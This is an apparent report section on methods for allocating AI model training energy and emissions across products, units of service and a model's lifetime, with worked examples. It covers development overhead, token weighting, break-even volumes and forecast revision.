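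Correcting the number still leaves the question of which models to count it toward. Many later models can use the design that a search finds, so counting the whole search toward the first one makes that model look wasteful and the rest look efficient.

Abandoned models raise the same problem. If a developer trains three large models and releases one, the training of the other two appears in its annual inventory but in no product footprint, unless it is counted toward the released model. Counting it there seems fair if all three were attempts at the same product. It's harder to defend if an abandoned model had a different purpose, or if its results will mostly help a later model. The released model's footprint would then depend on what else the developer cancelled that year.

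A developer could pool this shared work and divide it among its released models in proportion to their final runs, which is simple but can be quite inaccurate. Moshi's text component used 57% of the compute in the project's final runs, but only 14% of the project's total. This method would assign the text component about four times the compute it used, and would assign too little to the speech components that needed most of the research.

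A better rule is to assign development work to a specific model where the logs allow it, and to pool only the remainder. Reports should list the pooled amount on a separate line, because it depends on a convention that may differ between developers. Intermediate models that the developer also releases should get a share. For example, BigScience published some of its smaller models, so assigning all the experiments to the largest model overstates that model's footprint.

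### Updates after release

Developers often continue to train a model after release, for example to make it safer or to refresh its knowledge. Bashir and colleagues describe two ways to account for this. The developer can treat the update as a new model, or it can add the update's energy and compute to the old model's and spread them over the remaining use. There is no standard for choosing between them.

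The earlier hypothetical model spreads 6,000 MWh of training energy over 12 billion queries, at 0.5 Wh each. After 8 billion queries, the developer uses 600 MWh on an update that replaces the old version. If it adds this energy to the old model's total, it assigns the remaining 2,000 MWh plus the 600 to the last 4 billion queries, or 0.65 Wh each. If it treats the update as a new model that inherits none of the original training energy, it assigns those queries only 0.15 Wh each. It must then assign all of the original 6,000 MWh to the first 8 billion queries, which raises their figure from 0.5 to 0.75 Wh each after customers have reported the lower one.

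Both methods account for 6,600 MWh, but the second makes the current version appear to have needed almost no training. A developer that updated its model every few months could report very little training energy for whichever version was on sale. Adding the update's energy to the old model's total is therefore more sensible when the update starts from the old parameters and replaces them. A model trained from scratch should have its own total. If the old and new versions both stay in service, the developer must divide the energy of the original training between them, as it would among separate models built on a common base.

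### Three tiers of reporting

Manufacturers in many industries have product category rules, which specify what a footprint for a given type of product must include. AI models have none. Bashir and colleagues think it is too early to write them and propose three tiers in the meantime, according to what prevents a developer from reporting more:

| | Tier 1: possible now | Tier 2: needs more data | Tier 3: needs agreement |
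|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Final run | Experiments, failed runs and data processing | How to divide a base model and shared data |
| Power | Whole system during the final run | Whole system during all activities | How to divide the power of a shared cluster |
| Hardware | Public estimates | Data from operators and suppliers | Common rules for hardware footprints |
| Place | Annual grid average, by location | Hourly grid rates | Average or marginal rates, by location or market |

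Tier 1's weak point is its activity boundary. Bashir and colleagues themselves note that ISO 14044 permits an exclusion only if it is minor, typically below 1% of energy or mass, and that development far exceeds this. A Tier 1 figure is therefore a lower bound on the full training footprint. Tier 1 does require developers to list what they left out and estimate its size. A developer that can do this for its experiments is already close to Tier 2, since calculating the multiplier requires only the total chip-hours in its logs.

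The Lucie assessment roughly meets Tier 1's requirements. Léobet and colleagues state that they left out failed runs and earlier tuning, the construction of the buildings, staff activities, and all use of the model after training. They say that omitting the failed runs and tuning probably makes the footprint too low "by an unknown factor". The multipliers of similar projects give some idea of that factor. Lucie's 21 tonnes would become about 32 with the OLMo family's multiplier of 1.5, and about 118 with Olmo 3's multiplier of 5.6.

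## Choosing the unit of service

Once an assessor has a training total, they must choose what to divide it by. According to Bashir and colleagues, ISO 14044 requires this functional unit to be clearly defined, measurable and suited to the goal of the study. If the study compares two products, their units must also represent the same function at the same quality.

Transport studies show that the choice of unit can change which option ranks best. Suppose a car emits 200 grams per kilometre with 1.5 people in it, and a bus emits 1,000 grams with 20. The car emits far less per vehicle-kilometre, but the bus emits less per passenger-kilometre, at 50 grams against 133. A loaded lorry emits far less than either per tonne-kilometre, but it doesn't carry passengers, which is why the standard requires the options compared to have the same function.

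A loose definition can also make estimates seem to disagree more than they do. In Bahi's database, 33 estimates for "a short chat answer" range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, but the five that describe the standard model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large commercial service, agree to within a factor of 1.8.

There are seven main candidates for AI:

| Unit | What it measures | Which uses carry too much training | Main weakness |
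|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Calls from users | Short, simple ones | One request to an agent can hide dozens of model calls |
| Output token | Text written | Long answers to short prompts | Ignores what the model reads |
| Input and output tokens, weighted | Text read and written | Depends on the weights | The right weights vary between services |
| Device-second | Time on a chip | Those on slow or half-empty chips | Grows with inefficiency |
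| FLOP | Arithmetic | Those with long inputs | Poor guide to energy |
| Completed task | Useful results | Easy tasks | No agreed test of quality |
| Economic value | Revenue | Expensive services | Changes with the price |

*SCI for AI Specification Ratified* announces a standard from the Green Software Foundation, an industry consortium. The standard accepts several of these units: tokens for language models, inferences for classifiers and FLOP for training efficiency. This is sensible within each kind of system, but it provides no common unit for comparing different kinds.

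### Requests

One possible unit is the request, which operators already count and users understand. But counting by request assigns each one the same share of training, however much work it involves. Bashir and colleagues cite energy differences of sixfold between requests to a single model and more than 25-fold across types of task.

According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, one request to an agent, a model that carries out a job in many steps, can trigger from 5 to more than 50 model calls. Bahi's reference value for a task delegated to a coding agent is 150 Wh, about 440 times that of a short chat answer, although it rests on one person's usage records. If every request were assigned 0.5 Wh of training energy, training would make up 60% of the chat answer's total energy and 0.3% of the agent task's.

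Counting model calls instead of requests would help only partly. Even if the agent made 50 calls, each would use about 3 Wh, nine times as much as the chat answer.

### Reading and writing tokens

Token counts track the amount of work more closely, but writing a token takes more energy than reading one. A model reads a whole prompt in parallel, so each parameter the chip fetches from memory is used for thousands of tokens at once. It writes one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again every time. The arithmetic per token is about the same, but writing moves far more data between memory and processor.

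*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* assumes that an output token takes three times the energy of an input token. This ratio is a convention, and measured ratios are higher. Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, cite a study that found a ratio of 11 to 1. Their own tests, which ran one request at a time, found ratios of roughly 150–230 to 1 with basic software and 750–850 to 1 with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

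The vLLM ratios are hard to believe. vLLM supposedly read 112,000 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model in 3.5 seconds. Reading takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP here, not counting the work of relating the tokens to one another. The chip would have needed nearly 6 seconds for this at its rated peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second. The software probably reused results stored during the warm-up run, which would make reading look much less demanding than it is.

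Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, prevented such reuse by starting every prompt with a random string. They tested a model with 119 billion parameters, of which it uses 6 billion for any one token, on inputs of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens. For one request at a time on two chips, their fitted formula for the chips' energy in watt-hours is

$$E = 0.077 + 0.00347\,I + 0.0000997\,I^2 + 0.567\,O + 0.00859\,IO$$

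where I and O are thousands of input and output tokens. The squared term arises because the model compares each input token with the others, and the last term because each new output token refers back to the whole input. On this formula, an output token takes about 150 times the energy of an input token when the input is 10,000 tokens long, and about 100 times when it is 100,000.

Batching, or handling many requests together, narrows the gap because each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on 16 requests at once, each with about 4,000 input tokens. Their totals imply a ratio of at least 35 to 1. Commercial services often use larger batches, so 3 to 1 is conceivable for them, but nobody should treat it as a constant.

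The ratio matters most for long inputs. In a request with 9,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the input makes up 75% of the weighted total if each output token counts as 3 input tokens, 45% if it counts as 11, and 8% if it counts as 100.

### Where token counts go wrong

Many estimates avoid choosing weights by counting only output tokens. This works tolerably for short prompts but less well for long ones. By the formula from Krupp and colleagues, a 1,000-token answer takes 0.77 Wh after an input of 10,000 tokens and 7.0 Wh after one of 200,000, yet counting only output tokens gives both answers the same share of training. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found the same problem at much shorter lengths. One coding model used 64.5% more energy per output token on the task with longer inputs, although the outputs were of similar length.

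Measuring energy per output token can also make a wordy model look efficient. When Vellaisamy and colleagues raised the output from 10 to 512 tokens per request, the energy per output token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, because the longer answers spread the fixed work of reading the prompt over more tokens. But the energy per request rose fivefold, from about 74 to 371 joules. The extra energy would be wasted if the user needed only ten tokens.

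For agents, the input needs a further division. An agent rereads its growing context at every step, and the server can store, or cache, earlier results to avoid repeating most of the work. One analyst in Bahi's database puts a million output tokens at 1,950 Wh. The same number of input tokens takes a fifth of that (390 Wh) if they are fresh and a fiftieth (39 Wh) if they are cached. Take an agent that makes 20 calls, starts with 10,000 tokens of context, adds 5,000 before each later call and writes 500 tokens per call:

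| Tokens | Number | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 105,000 | 41 |
| Cached input | 1,045,000 | 41 |
| Output | 10,000 | 20 |

Output makes up under 1% of the tokens but uses about a fifth of the energy. Counting the cached tokens as fresh input would raise the total from about 100 Wh to 470 Wh. The energy per cached token is the least certain number here, since no provider discloses it and another analyst's estimates range from 1% to 25% of the rate for fresh input.

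Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which by Bahi's figures takes about 14 times the energy of a short chat answer. Users may never see these extra tokens, but each takes about as much energy to write as a visible one. The problem is therefore mostly a failure to count the hidden tokens, although Bashir and colleagues regard it as a failure of token units in general. A provider can count them easily, but a customer who sees only the final answer can't.

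Even with them included, tokens are not a good basis for comparing models. Two models may use the same energy per token, but if one solves a problem in 500 tokens and the other takes 5,000, the second uses ten times as much energy per solution.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are a smaller problem. If one model's tokenizer splits a document into 1,300 tokens and another's splits it into 1,600, the second model's figure per token is 19% lower for the same energy. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, this variation is usually smaller than the uncertainty about training or the electricity supply. Dividing by words or characters instead would remove most of the variation for a given language.

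### Images and speech

A token of text has no exact counterpart in a picture or a recording. Some models split images and sound into tokens, but these aren't equivalent to pieces of words. Bashir and colleagues suggest time or pixel counts for vision and seconds of audio for speech. Counting files is too crude, because clips and models differ so much that Bahi's range for one short video is 4.3 to 944 Wh.

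*Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* avoids the problem by using a whole year of service as its unit. It estimates that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, caused 463 tonnes of CO2e in a year with 75 million visits and 150 million images. The total includes training all the versions of the model, as well as users' devices and networks. It assumes that half the visits led to a request and that each request returned four images, so the total comes to 6.2 grams per visit, 12.3 grams per request or 3.1 grams per image. A year of service is a good unit for finding the largest sources of emissions, but not for comparing two services unless they do a similar amount of work.

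### Chip time and FLOP

Device-seconds, or seconds of processor time, apply equally to text, images and speech. They also track resource use more closely than the number of requests does. But the operator has to measure them, and when a chip handles 16 requests at once, the operator has to decide how to split each second among them.

Chip time is a poor unit for comparing organisations, although Bashir and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. Suppose two services give the same answers on the same chips, with the same training total and the same number of answers, but one needs one chip-second per answer and the other needs two. Both use about the same operating energy per chip-second, but the slower service has half as much training energy per chip-second because the same total is spread over twice as many. It therefore has the smaller footprint per unit, although it uses twice the electricity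 to run. Chip time can help divide one operator's training total among its users, but it measures what a service consumes rather than what users receive.

FLOP have the same weakness and another one. Reading and writing a token take similar numbers of FLOP, so a FLOP-based division gives them nearly equal weight, even though they use very different amounts of energy. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* notes that FLOP often correlate poorly with both energy and running time. FLOP are still useful for describing the size of a training run.

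### Completed tasks and economic value

Most users want a finished task, such as a correct summary or a working program. If a model uses 0.3 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success takes 0.6 Wh on average. A second model that uses 0.4 Wh per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time takes about 0.44 Wh per success. The first model therefore uses less energy per request but more per completed task.

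Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving*, tested a unit that includes quality. They ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and two of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion), mainly on summarising news articles. At each request rate, they counted a token only if its answer met three conditions. The first token had to arrive within a second, later tokens could take at most 200 milliseconds each, and the answer had to reach a chosen quality score. The scores came from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. Wu and colleagues then calculated

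$$\text{emissions per unit} = \frac{\text{emissions from all tokens}}{\text{number of tokens that meet the conditions}}$$

The emissions cover electricity and hardware manufacture, but not training.

At one request per second and a very low quality threshold of −5, the smallest Qwen model had the lowest emissions per unit, but it had the highest once the threshold passed 5. At 15, the largest model had the lowest emissions per unit, and the smallest emitted more than 1.8 times as much per unit because so few of its tokens counted. When traffic rose above four requests per second, the 32-billion-parameter model was too slow to meet the time limits, and the 14-billion-parameter model became the best choice for high quality.

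Other rankings also reversed. Storing each parameter of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced emissions at the low threshold but increased them at a high one. The older L40 chip had lower emissions than the H100 when traffic was light but higher emissions when it was heavy.

The experiment shows convincingly that a quality requirement can reverse a ranking. The sizes of the differences are less certain, because each test ran once, on a single chip, and relied on one automatic judge. The unit also counts tokens, so a model that writes an acceptable answer at twice the necessary length is credited with twice as many units. An answer just below the quality threshold gets no credit, though few users would consider it worthless.

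*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* does not use a per-task unit for now because there is no auditable measure of output quality. This objection is fair for general chat but weaker for narrow tasks with a clear test, such as writing code that must pass a given set of checks.

If the unit is economic value, price stands in for a judgment of quality, but a provider could then halve its footprint per dollar by doubling its prices. For the framework's example company, which spends $100,000 a year, an average emissions factor for data-processing services gives 13.4 tonnes of CO2e, while a calculation from its tokens gives 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes. Spending is a reasonable stopgap for a customer who has only an invoice, but it is a poor basis for comparing models.

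### One training total divided six ways

The hypothetical model from earlier sections used 6,000 MWh for training and answered 12 billion requests. Suppose half of these were classifications, in which it read 500 tokens and wrote a single one-token word. The others were 4,000-token conversations, in which it read 3,000 tokens and wrote 1,000. Each pair of one classification and one conversation then carries 1 Wh, or 1,000 milliwatt-hours (mWh), of training:

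| Basis for division | Classification (mWh) | Conversation (mWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 | 500 |
| Output tokens | 1 | 999 |
| All tokens equally (close to FLOP) | 111 | 889 |
| Tokens weighted 1 to 3 | 77 | 923 |
| Device-seconds, if the conversation takes 6 times as long | 143 | 857 |
| Device-seconds, if it takes 25 times as long | 38 | 962 |

Every row accounts for the full 6,000 MWh, but the classification's share varies by a factor of 500 and the conversation's by only a factor of two. A company that sells classification therefore has far more to gain from the choice of unit than one that sells chat.

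### Fairness and forecasting

Bashir and colleagues describe a trade-off between fairness and ease of forecasting. A unit that follows resource use gives demanding requests a larger share of training, but the developer has to predict more about how people will use the model. If the unit is the request, the developer only has to forecast how many there will be. Using tokens also requires a forecast of request length, and using device-seconds requires a forecast of how much work each request will involve.

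Suppose the developer in the example correctly forecasts 12 billion requests but gets the mix wrong, and 11 billion turn out to be classifications. At 500 mWh per request, it still assigns all 6,000 MWh of training energy. If it had used device-seconds with the 25-fold difference, it would have assigned only about 1,400 MWh, leaving more than three quarters of the training energy out of its product footprints until it corrected the footprints.

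The developer plans how many chips to buy or rent for a model, so unlike outsiders, it can forecast total device-seconds without predicting each kind of request. The plan may be wrong, and more efficient software could reduce the device-seconds needed for the same service.

Allocating training to customers by their resource use may also be unfair. A long conversation uses more electricity than a classification, but it doesn't use up more of the trained model. If customers are responsible for training mainly because their payments fund the next model, revenue would be a better guide to each customer's share. But resource use is easier to check and harder to manipulate through pricing, which is a good practical reason to prefer it.

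Because no single unit suits every purpose, Bashir and colleagues recommend reporting two. For a text service, the main unit would be tokens and the second would be based on computation, and the operator would note how it measured each. Providers already record tokens for billing, and they could measure chip time on a representative sample of requests.

For comparisons between models, a better second unit is a completed task that passes a stated quality test, at least where such a test exists. The developer should also publish the average number of input and output tokens per request, so that readers can convert between units. In the example, the averages are 1,750 input tokens and about 500 output tokens. If each output token counts three times as much as an input token, 0.5 Wh of training energy per request converts to 0.15 Wh per thousand input tokens and 0.46 Wh per thousand output tokens.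 Readers can redo the calculation with other weights.

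## Spreading training over a model's service life

Once an assessor has a training total and a unit of service, the main unknown left is the lifetime volume. Call the training total T, the lifetime volume N and the operating footprint per unit c. Each unit carries T/N of training, so training's share of the footprint is

$$f = \frac{T/N}{T/N + c} = \frac{T}{T + Nc}$$

The share is one half when T and Nc are equal, which happens at the break-even volume

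$$N^* = \frac{T}{c}$$

Past that point the share falls quickly at first and then slowly, to 25% at three times the break-even volume, 10% at nine times and 1% at 99 times.

Training's share of the total footprint also determines how much a wrong forecast matters. If the forecast of N is 20% too high, the training energy per unit is 17% too low for any model. The total footprint per unit is then about 8% too low if training makes up half of it, but less than 1% if training makes up 5%.

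### Break-even in energy

Bashir and colleagues assume that training a leading model takes about 45,000 MWh. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, answering about 190 billion queries uses the same amount of energy (45 billion Wh ÷ 0.24 Wh). ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, a model's use matches its training energy after about 75 days. At 100 million queries a day, it takes about five years, which is much longer than most models stay in service.

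The 75-day estimate combines one company's traffic with another's energy figure. ChatGPT also divides its messages among several models, so any one of them could take a good deal longer. But traffic has probably grown since, which would shorten the time. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports more than a billion by July 2026.

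Other models can break even much later or much earlier than this example. The largest training runs in the data Bashir and colleagues use took over 200,000 MWh, which would raise break-even to more than 830 billion queries. A reasoning model that took 45,000 MWh to train and uses 4.7 Wh per answer would break even after fewer than 10 billion queries.

The formula treats c as constant, but developers keep making their services more efficient. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* therefore adds up the operating energy of each period and defines the crossover point as the time when the sum reaches the training energy. Suppose training took 45,000 MWh and the model answers 2.5 billion queries a day at 0.24 Wh each, which uses 600 MWh a day. At that rate, crossover comes after 75 days. If new software halves the daily use after 50 days, the model has used 30,000 MWh by then and takes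 another 50 days to use the remaining 15,000 MWh, so crossover comes after 100 days. The improvement lowers total energy use but raises training's share of it.

### Break-even in FLOP

Counting arithmetic instead of energy gives a simple rule for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because working out how to adjust the parameters needs roughly twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction. A model with P parameters and D training tokens therefore takes about 6PD FLOP to train and 2PM FLOP to serve M tokens. The two are equal when

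$$2PM = 6PD, \quad \text{or} \quad M = 3D$$

The break-even point doesn't depend on the model's size, which cancels out. OLMo 2 7B, trained on 4 trillion tokens, would break even after serving 12 trillion, and so would a model ten times as large trained on the same amount of text. The rule also works for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as long as P counts only the parameters used.

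The break-even point of 3 times the training tokens counts only the compute of the final training run, not experiments. With a development multiplier of 5.6, like Olmo 3's, it would rise to about 17 times the training tokens, assuming that chip-hours are a fair guide to FLOP.

Break-even can come much earlier in energy than in FLOP because chips usually do less arithmetic per joule in inference than in training. Training keeps the chips busy, while a chip that is generating answers spends much of its time fetching parameters or waiting for requests. Training OLMo 2 7B took as much energy as serving 7.7 billion requests at eight per second. If requests average 500 tokens of input and output, that is 3.9 trillion tokens, about a third of the 12 trillion that the FLOP rule gives. The two methods would agree only if requests averaged about 1,560 tokens.

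Other differences can reduce the energy per token during deployment. A developer may serve the model on newer chips than it used for training, or store the parameters in fewer bits. Cached input tokens also take very little arithmetic or energy, so a service that counts them as ordinary served tokens will seem to reach break-even earlier than it does.

### The share at different levels of use

Bashir and colleagues calculated the training share for four levels of traffic and two boundaries. The narrow boundary covers the final run, and the wide one, which adds development, makes T about five times as large. They don't state the operating energy or the service life behind their percentages, but 0.24 Wh per request over three years reproduces them. (So does 0.43 Wh over 20 months.) Three years is longer than leading models have usually lasted, so the last two columns repeat the calculation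 with 0.24 Wh and 20 months:

| Requests per day | Narrow, as published | Wide, as published | Narrow, 20 months | Wide, 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 94% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| 100 million | 63% | 89% | 75% | 94% |
| 2.5 billion | 6% | 25% | 11% | 38% |
| 10 billion | 2% | 8% | 3% | 13% |

Leaving out training barely changes the footprint of an extremely popular model but removes nearly all of the footprint of a rarely used one. At 2.5 billion requests a day, the result depends heavily on whether development is included.

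Making T five times as large has the same effect on the share as making N five times as small, at any level of traffic. The formula therefore doesn't support the suggestion by Bashir and colleagues that the boundary is the main source of variation when a model has few users, and the lifetime forecast when it has many. Traffic does affect how much either error matters. On the published assumptions, the wide boundary makes the total footprint nearly five times as large at 10 million requests a day, but only 7% larger at 10 billion.

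For small models, the footprint of a request stops depending strongly on lifetime volume after fewer requests. Fernandez and colleagues find that OLMo 2 7B reaches this point after tens of billions of requests. This is consistent with the energy figures, since training makes up about 20% of the total at 30 billion requests, so doubling the volume would reduce the energy per request by only about 10%.

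Company-wide or industry-wide splits are a poor substitute for this calculation because this year's training is mostly for models that aren't in service yet. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* cites an estimate that inference takes 80% to 90% of all AI computing. If training runs are growing, the models now answering queries took less computing to train, so training's share of a typical query is below the 10% to 20% that this split implies.

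### A worked example for a customer

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* applies the method to its example company, which spends $100,000 a year on 13.2 billion input tokens and 4.4 billion output tokens. The paper assumes that training the model emitted 10,000 tonnes of CO2e and that the model will process 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime, which gives 0.1 kg of CO2e per million tokens.

Operation takes 0.32 Wh per thousand input tokens and 0.96 Wh per thousand output tokens, or 8,448 kWh in all. Multiplying by 1.45 for the data centre's overhead gives about 12,250 kWh. The footprint, using the average emissions of the local grid, is then:

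| Item | Calculation | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 12,250 kWh × 0.282 kg | 3.45 |
| Hardware manufacture | 17,600 million tokens × 0.017 kg | 0.30 |
| Training | 17,600 million tokens × 0.1 kg | 1.76 |
| Total | | 5.51 |

The framework gives a total of 5.4 tonnes, slightly less than its own inputs produce. Training accounts for 1.76 tonnes, which is 32% of the whole footprint and 47% of everything other than training. The framework describes training as roughly 32% of the "operational total", which sounds as if the total excluded training.

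The energy per token comes from Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt, which already includes data-centre overhead, so multiplying by 1.45 counts the overhead twice. Without that multiplication, the total is 4.4 tonnes and training's share is 40%. The framework's lower, market-based total of 3.7 tonnes applies the provider's clean-electricity contracts to operation but still counts training at the grid's average emissions, which inflates training's share to 47%. If the same contracts covered half of the electricity for training as well, the share would be about 30%.

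These corrections are small beside the uncertainty about lifetime volume, as the original inputs show:

| Lifetime tokens | Training per million tokens | Company's training (tonnes) | Company's total (tonnes) | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1 kg | 17.6 | 21.4 | 82% |
| 10^14 | 0.1 kg | 1.76 | 5.5 | 32% |
| 10^15 | 0.01 kg | 0.18 | 3.9 | 4.5% |

The framework gives the range as 5% to 83%, and the differences are only rounding.

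For a leading commercial model, 10^15 tokens looks more realistic than 10^13. At 2.5 billion messages a day and 500 tokens per message, ChatGPT would process about 9 × 10^14 tokens in two years. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that developers were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's programming interface by October 2026. At that rate, all the models on the interface together would pass 10^14 tokens in about two days, and a model with a tenth of the traffic would take about three weeks.

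The 10,000-tonne figure is also doubtful. It comes from the model card, or fact sheet, for Llama 3.3 70B, and the framework pairs the card's 11,390 tonnes with 7.0 million chip-hours. But on the card, Meta gives 11,390 tonnes alongside a cumulative 39.3 million chip-hours. For the 70-billion-parameter model, which used 7.0 million chip-hours, the card lists 2,040 tonnes. Using that figure would reduce the company's training emissions to 0.36 tonnes, or about 9% of its footprint.

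Llama 3.3 70B is probably too small a model for the example, though. Training that uses 45,000 MWh on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh causes 18,000 tonnes of emissions, and a wide boundary would raise that to about 90,000 tonnes. Spread over 10^15 tokens, the larger total comes to 0.09 kg per million tokens, close to the framework's default of 0.1 kg. The default may therefore be a reasonable guess for a popular model, even though both numbers used to derive it are probably too low.

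### Schedules for spreading the training

Dividing T by N gives one rate for the model's whole life. Annual reports also require a decision about how much training to assign to each year, and accountants have several ways to do this for machines and buildings. The hypothetical model from earlier, with 6,000 MWh of training and 2, 6 and 4 billion queries in its three years, gives these results, with the training energy per query in brackets:

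| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amount each year | 2,000 MWh (1.00 Wh) | 2,000 MWh (0.33 Wh) | 2,000 MWh (0.50 Wh) |
| In proportion to forecast volume | 1,000 MWh (0.50 Wh) | 3,000 MWh (0.50 Wh) | 2,000 MWh (0.50 Wh) |
| Everything in the first year | 6,000 MWh (3.00 Wh) | 0 | 0 |
| Declining: half of the remainder each year, the rest in the last | 3,000 MWh (1.50 Wh) | 1,500 MWh (0.25 Wh) | 1,500 MWh (0.38 Wh) |

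Accountants often depreciate a machine by output if use wears it out, and by time if it will become obsolete first. A model becomes obsolete without wearing out, which is a good argument for spreading its training energy by time. The developer also needs to forecast only the retirement date, not traffic. But the training energy per query then depends on how busy the service is. In the example, a customer's query in year 1 includes three times as much training energy as one in year 2, for the same service.

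*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* accepts allocating computer hardware's emissions by time as a fallback when data on its output is unavailable, but warns that this can misallocate emissions if use varies. The warning applies at least as strongly to new models, whose use can vary a great deal.

Assigning all the training energy to the first year needs no forecast, leaves none unassigned if the model is retired early, and matches the developer's annual inventory. But it is hard to defend as a product footprint, because a customer could avoid the training energy by waiting until the next calendar year to use the model. A declining schedule spreads the energy over several years, with more assigned to the earlier ones. It suits an asset that loses most of its value early, as a model may when competitors release better ones, but the rate of decline is arbitrary.

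For a product footprint, forecast volume is the best basis because it assigns every query the same share of training, but the forecast is the least certain number in the calculation.

### Making and correcting the forecast

Forecasting N requires estimates of the model's service life and traffic. Bashir and colleagues recommend estimating service life conservatively, based on how long similar models lasted. Their examples lasted about 13 months (Claude 2), 14 months (Llama 2), 16 months (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 25 months (GPT-4), while Llama 3 had passed 13 months and was still in service. They count some models' service lives only up to the release of a successor, although a model can remain in use after that. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so the range may not apply to current ones.

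The choice between a 13-month and a 25-month service life matters mainly for less popular models. If training uses 45,000 MWh and the model answers 100 million queries a day, training adds 1.14 Wh per query over the shorter life and 0.59 Wh over the longer one. At 2.5 billion queries a day, the choice changes the total footprint by only 8%.

Bashir and colleagues suggest estimating a model's future traffic from the developer's capacity plans. A forecast that extends current use unchanged may be too low. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. But some of that growth will go to newer models, so the current model's lifetime traffic will rise by less.

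Scope3, a company that measures emissions from digital services, proposes a monthly schedule. The developer forecasts the number of inferences for each month of the model's life, replaces each forecast with the actual number as it comes in, and revises the months that remain. The rate for future use is then

$$\text{new rate} = \frac{\text{training not yet assigned}}{\text{forecast of remaining volume}}$$

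Scope3's example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Before the release, it would have been reasonable to forecast a year of flat traffic, but visits to ChatGPT then rose by 55%. At the original rate, the first month would have received 13% of the training instead of the planned 8%. If traffic had stayed at the new level, the other 87% would have been spread over the remaining 11 months at a rate about 39% below the original. Recalculating the rate for the whole year, including the first month, would have lowered it by 35%.

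Even that revision would probably have been too small. Scope3 assumes 250 million queries a day, from 50 million visits with five queries each. A year later, users were sending ten times as many messages, though errors in the assumptions may explain part of the gap.

Correcting only future rates avoids reopening old reports, but later customers then report energy that earlier customers should have reported. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model first forecast 24 billion queries and assigned 0.25 Wh to each. After 2 billion queries, it has assigned 500 MWh. If it then lowers its forecast to the correct 12 billion, it spreads the remaining 5,500 MWh over 10 billion queries, at 0.55 Wh each. The correct rate was 0.50 Wh for every query, so customers in the first year reported half of what they should have.

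A developer also has a reason to forecast too high. Buyers compare models mostly when the models are new, which is when an optimistic forecast makes them look better. Publishing the forecast with the rate would let outsiders see when a developer had repeatedly been too optimistic.

### When a model retires early

If the developer retires the hypothetical model after 8 billion queries instead of 12 billion, it will have assigned only 4,000 MWh of the training energy at the planned 0.5 Wh per query, leaving 2,000 MWh unassigned.

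Bashir and colleagues would divide the remainder among the queries that did happen, which raises the final figure to 0.75 Wh. They would also have the developer update the figures it had already published. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* likewise recommends spreading a model's training over its actual life, however short, when a successor replaces it early. This gives the right average for the product. But a third of the training energy stays out of customers' inventories unless they also correct their past reports, and many may not bother for such a small item.

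The developer could instead report the 2,000 MWh as a loss on a separate line. No customer would have to restate anything, but the published footprint of the product would stay too low. A third possibility is to add the remainder to the successor's training total. This is the worst of the three, because a developer that replaced its models quickly could keep postponing part of the training energy, and the successor's footprint would include energy that had nothing to do with making it. (It would be different if the successor started from the old model's parameters.)

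A model that stays in service longer than forecast causes the opposite problem. Once the developer has assigned all 6,000 MWh, later queries are assigned no training energy, although they use the same model. Regularly revising the forecast makes this change less abrupt, because the rate starts to fall as soon as the developer expects a longer life.

### A separate line or a single figure

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes, as an interim measure, that developers report training on its own line instead of including it in the operating figure per token. The main reason is that a provider can measure its current operating energy, but the training energy per token depends on a disputed boundary and a forecast. Adding the two gives a total that looks as precise as a measurement but can change substantially when the forecast does.

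If a report lists training and inference separately, a customer can also recalculate either figure for a different electricity supply, which is useful because the two often happen in different places.

The argument for combining training and deployment in a single figure is that people will cite the smaller number if the two are reported separately. A provider could advertise 0.3 Wh per query and put the 0.5 Wh of training energy per query in a footnote. Readers would also need both figures to tell whether extra training that shortens answers saves energy overall.

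That is a good argument against publishing the operating figure alone, but a developer can publish the training figure, the operating figure and their sum. The framework itself lists training separately in its hypothetical company's footprint and includes it in the total.

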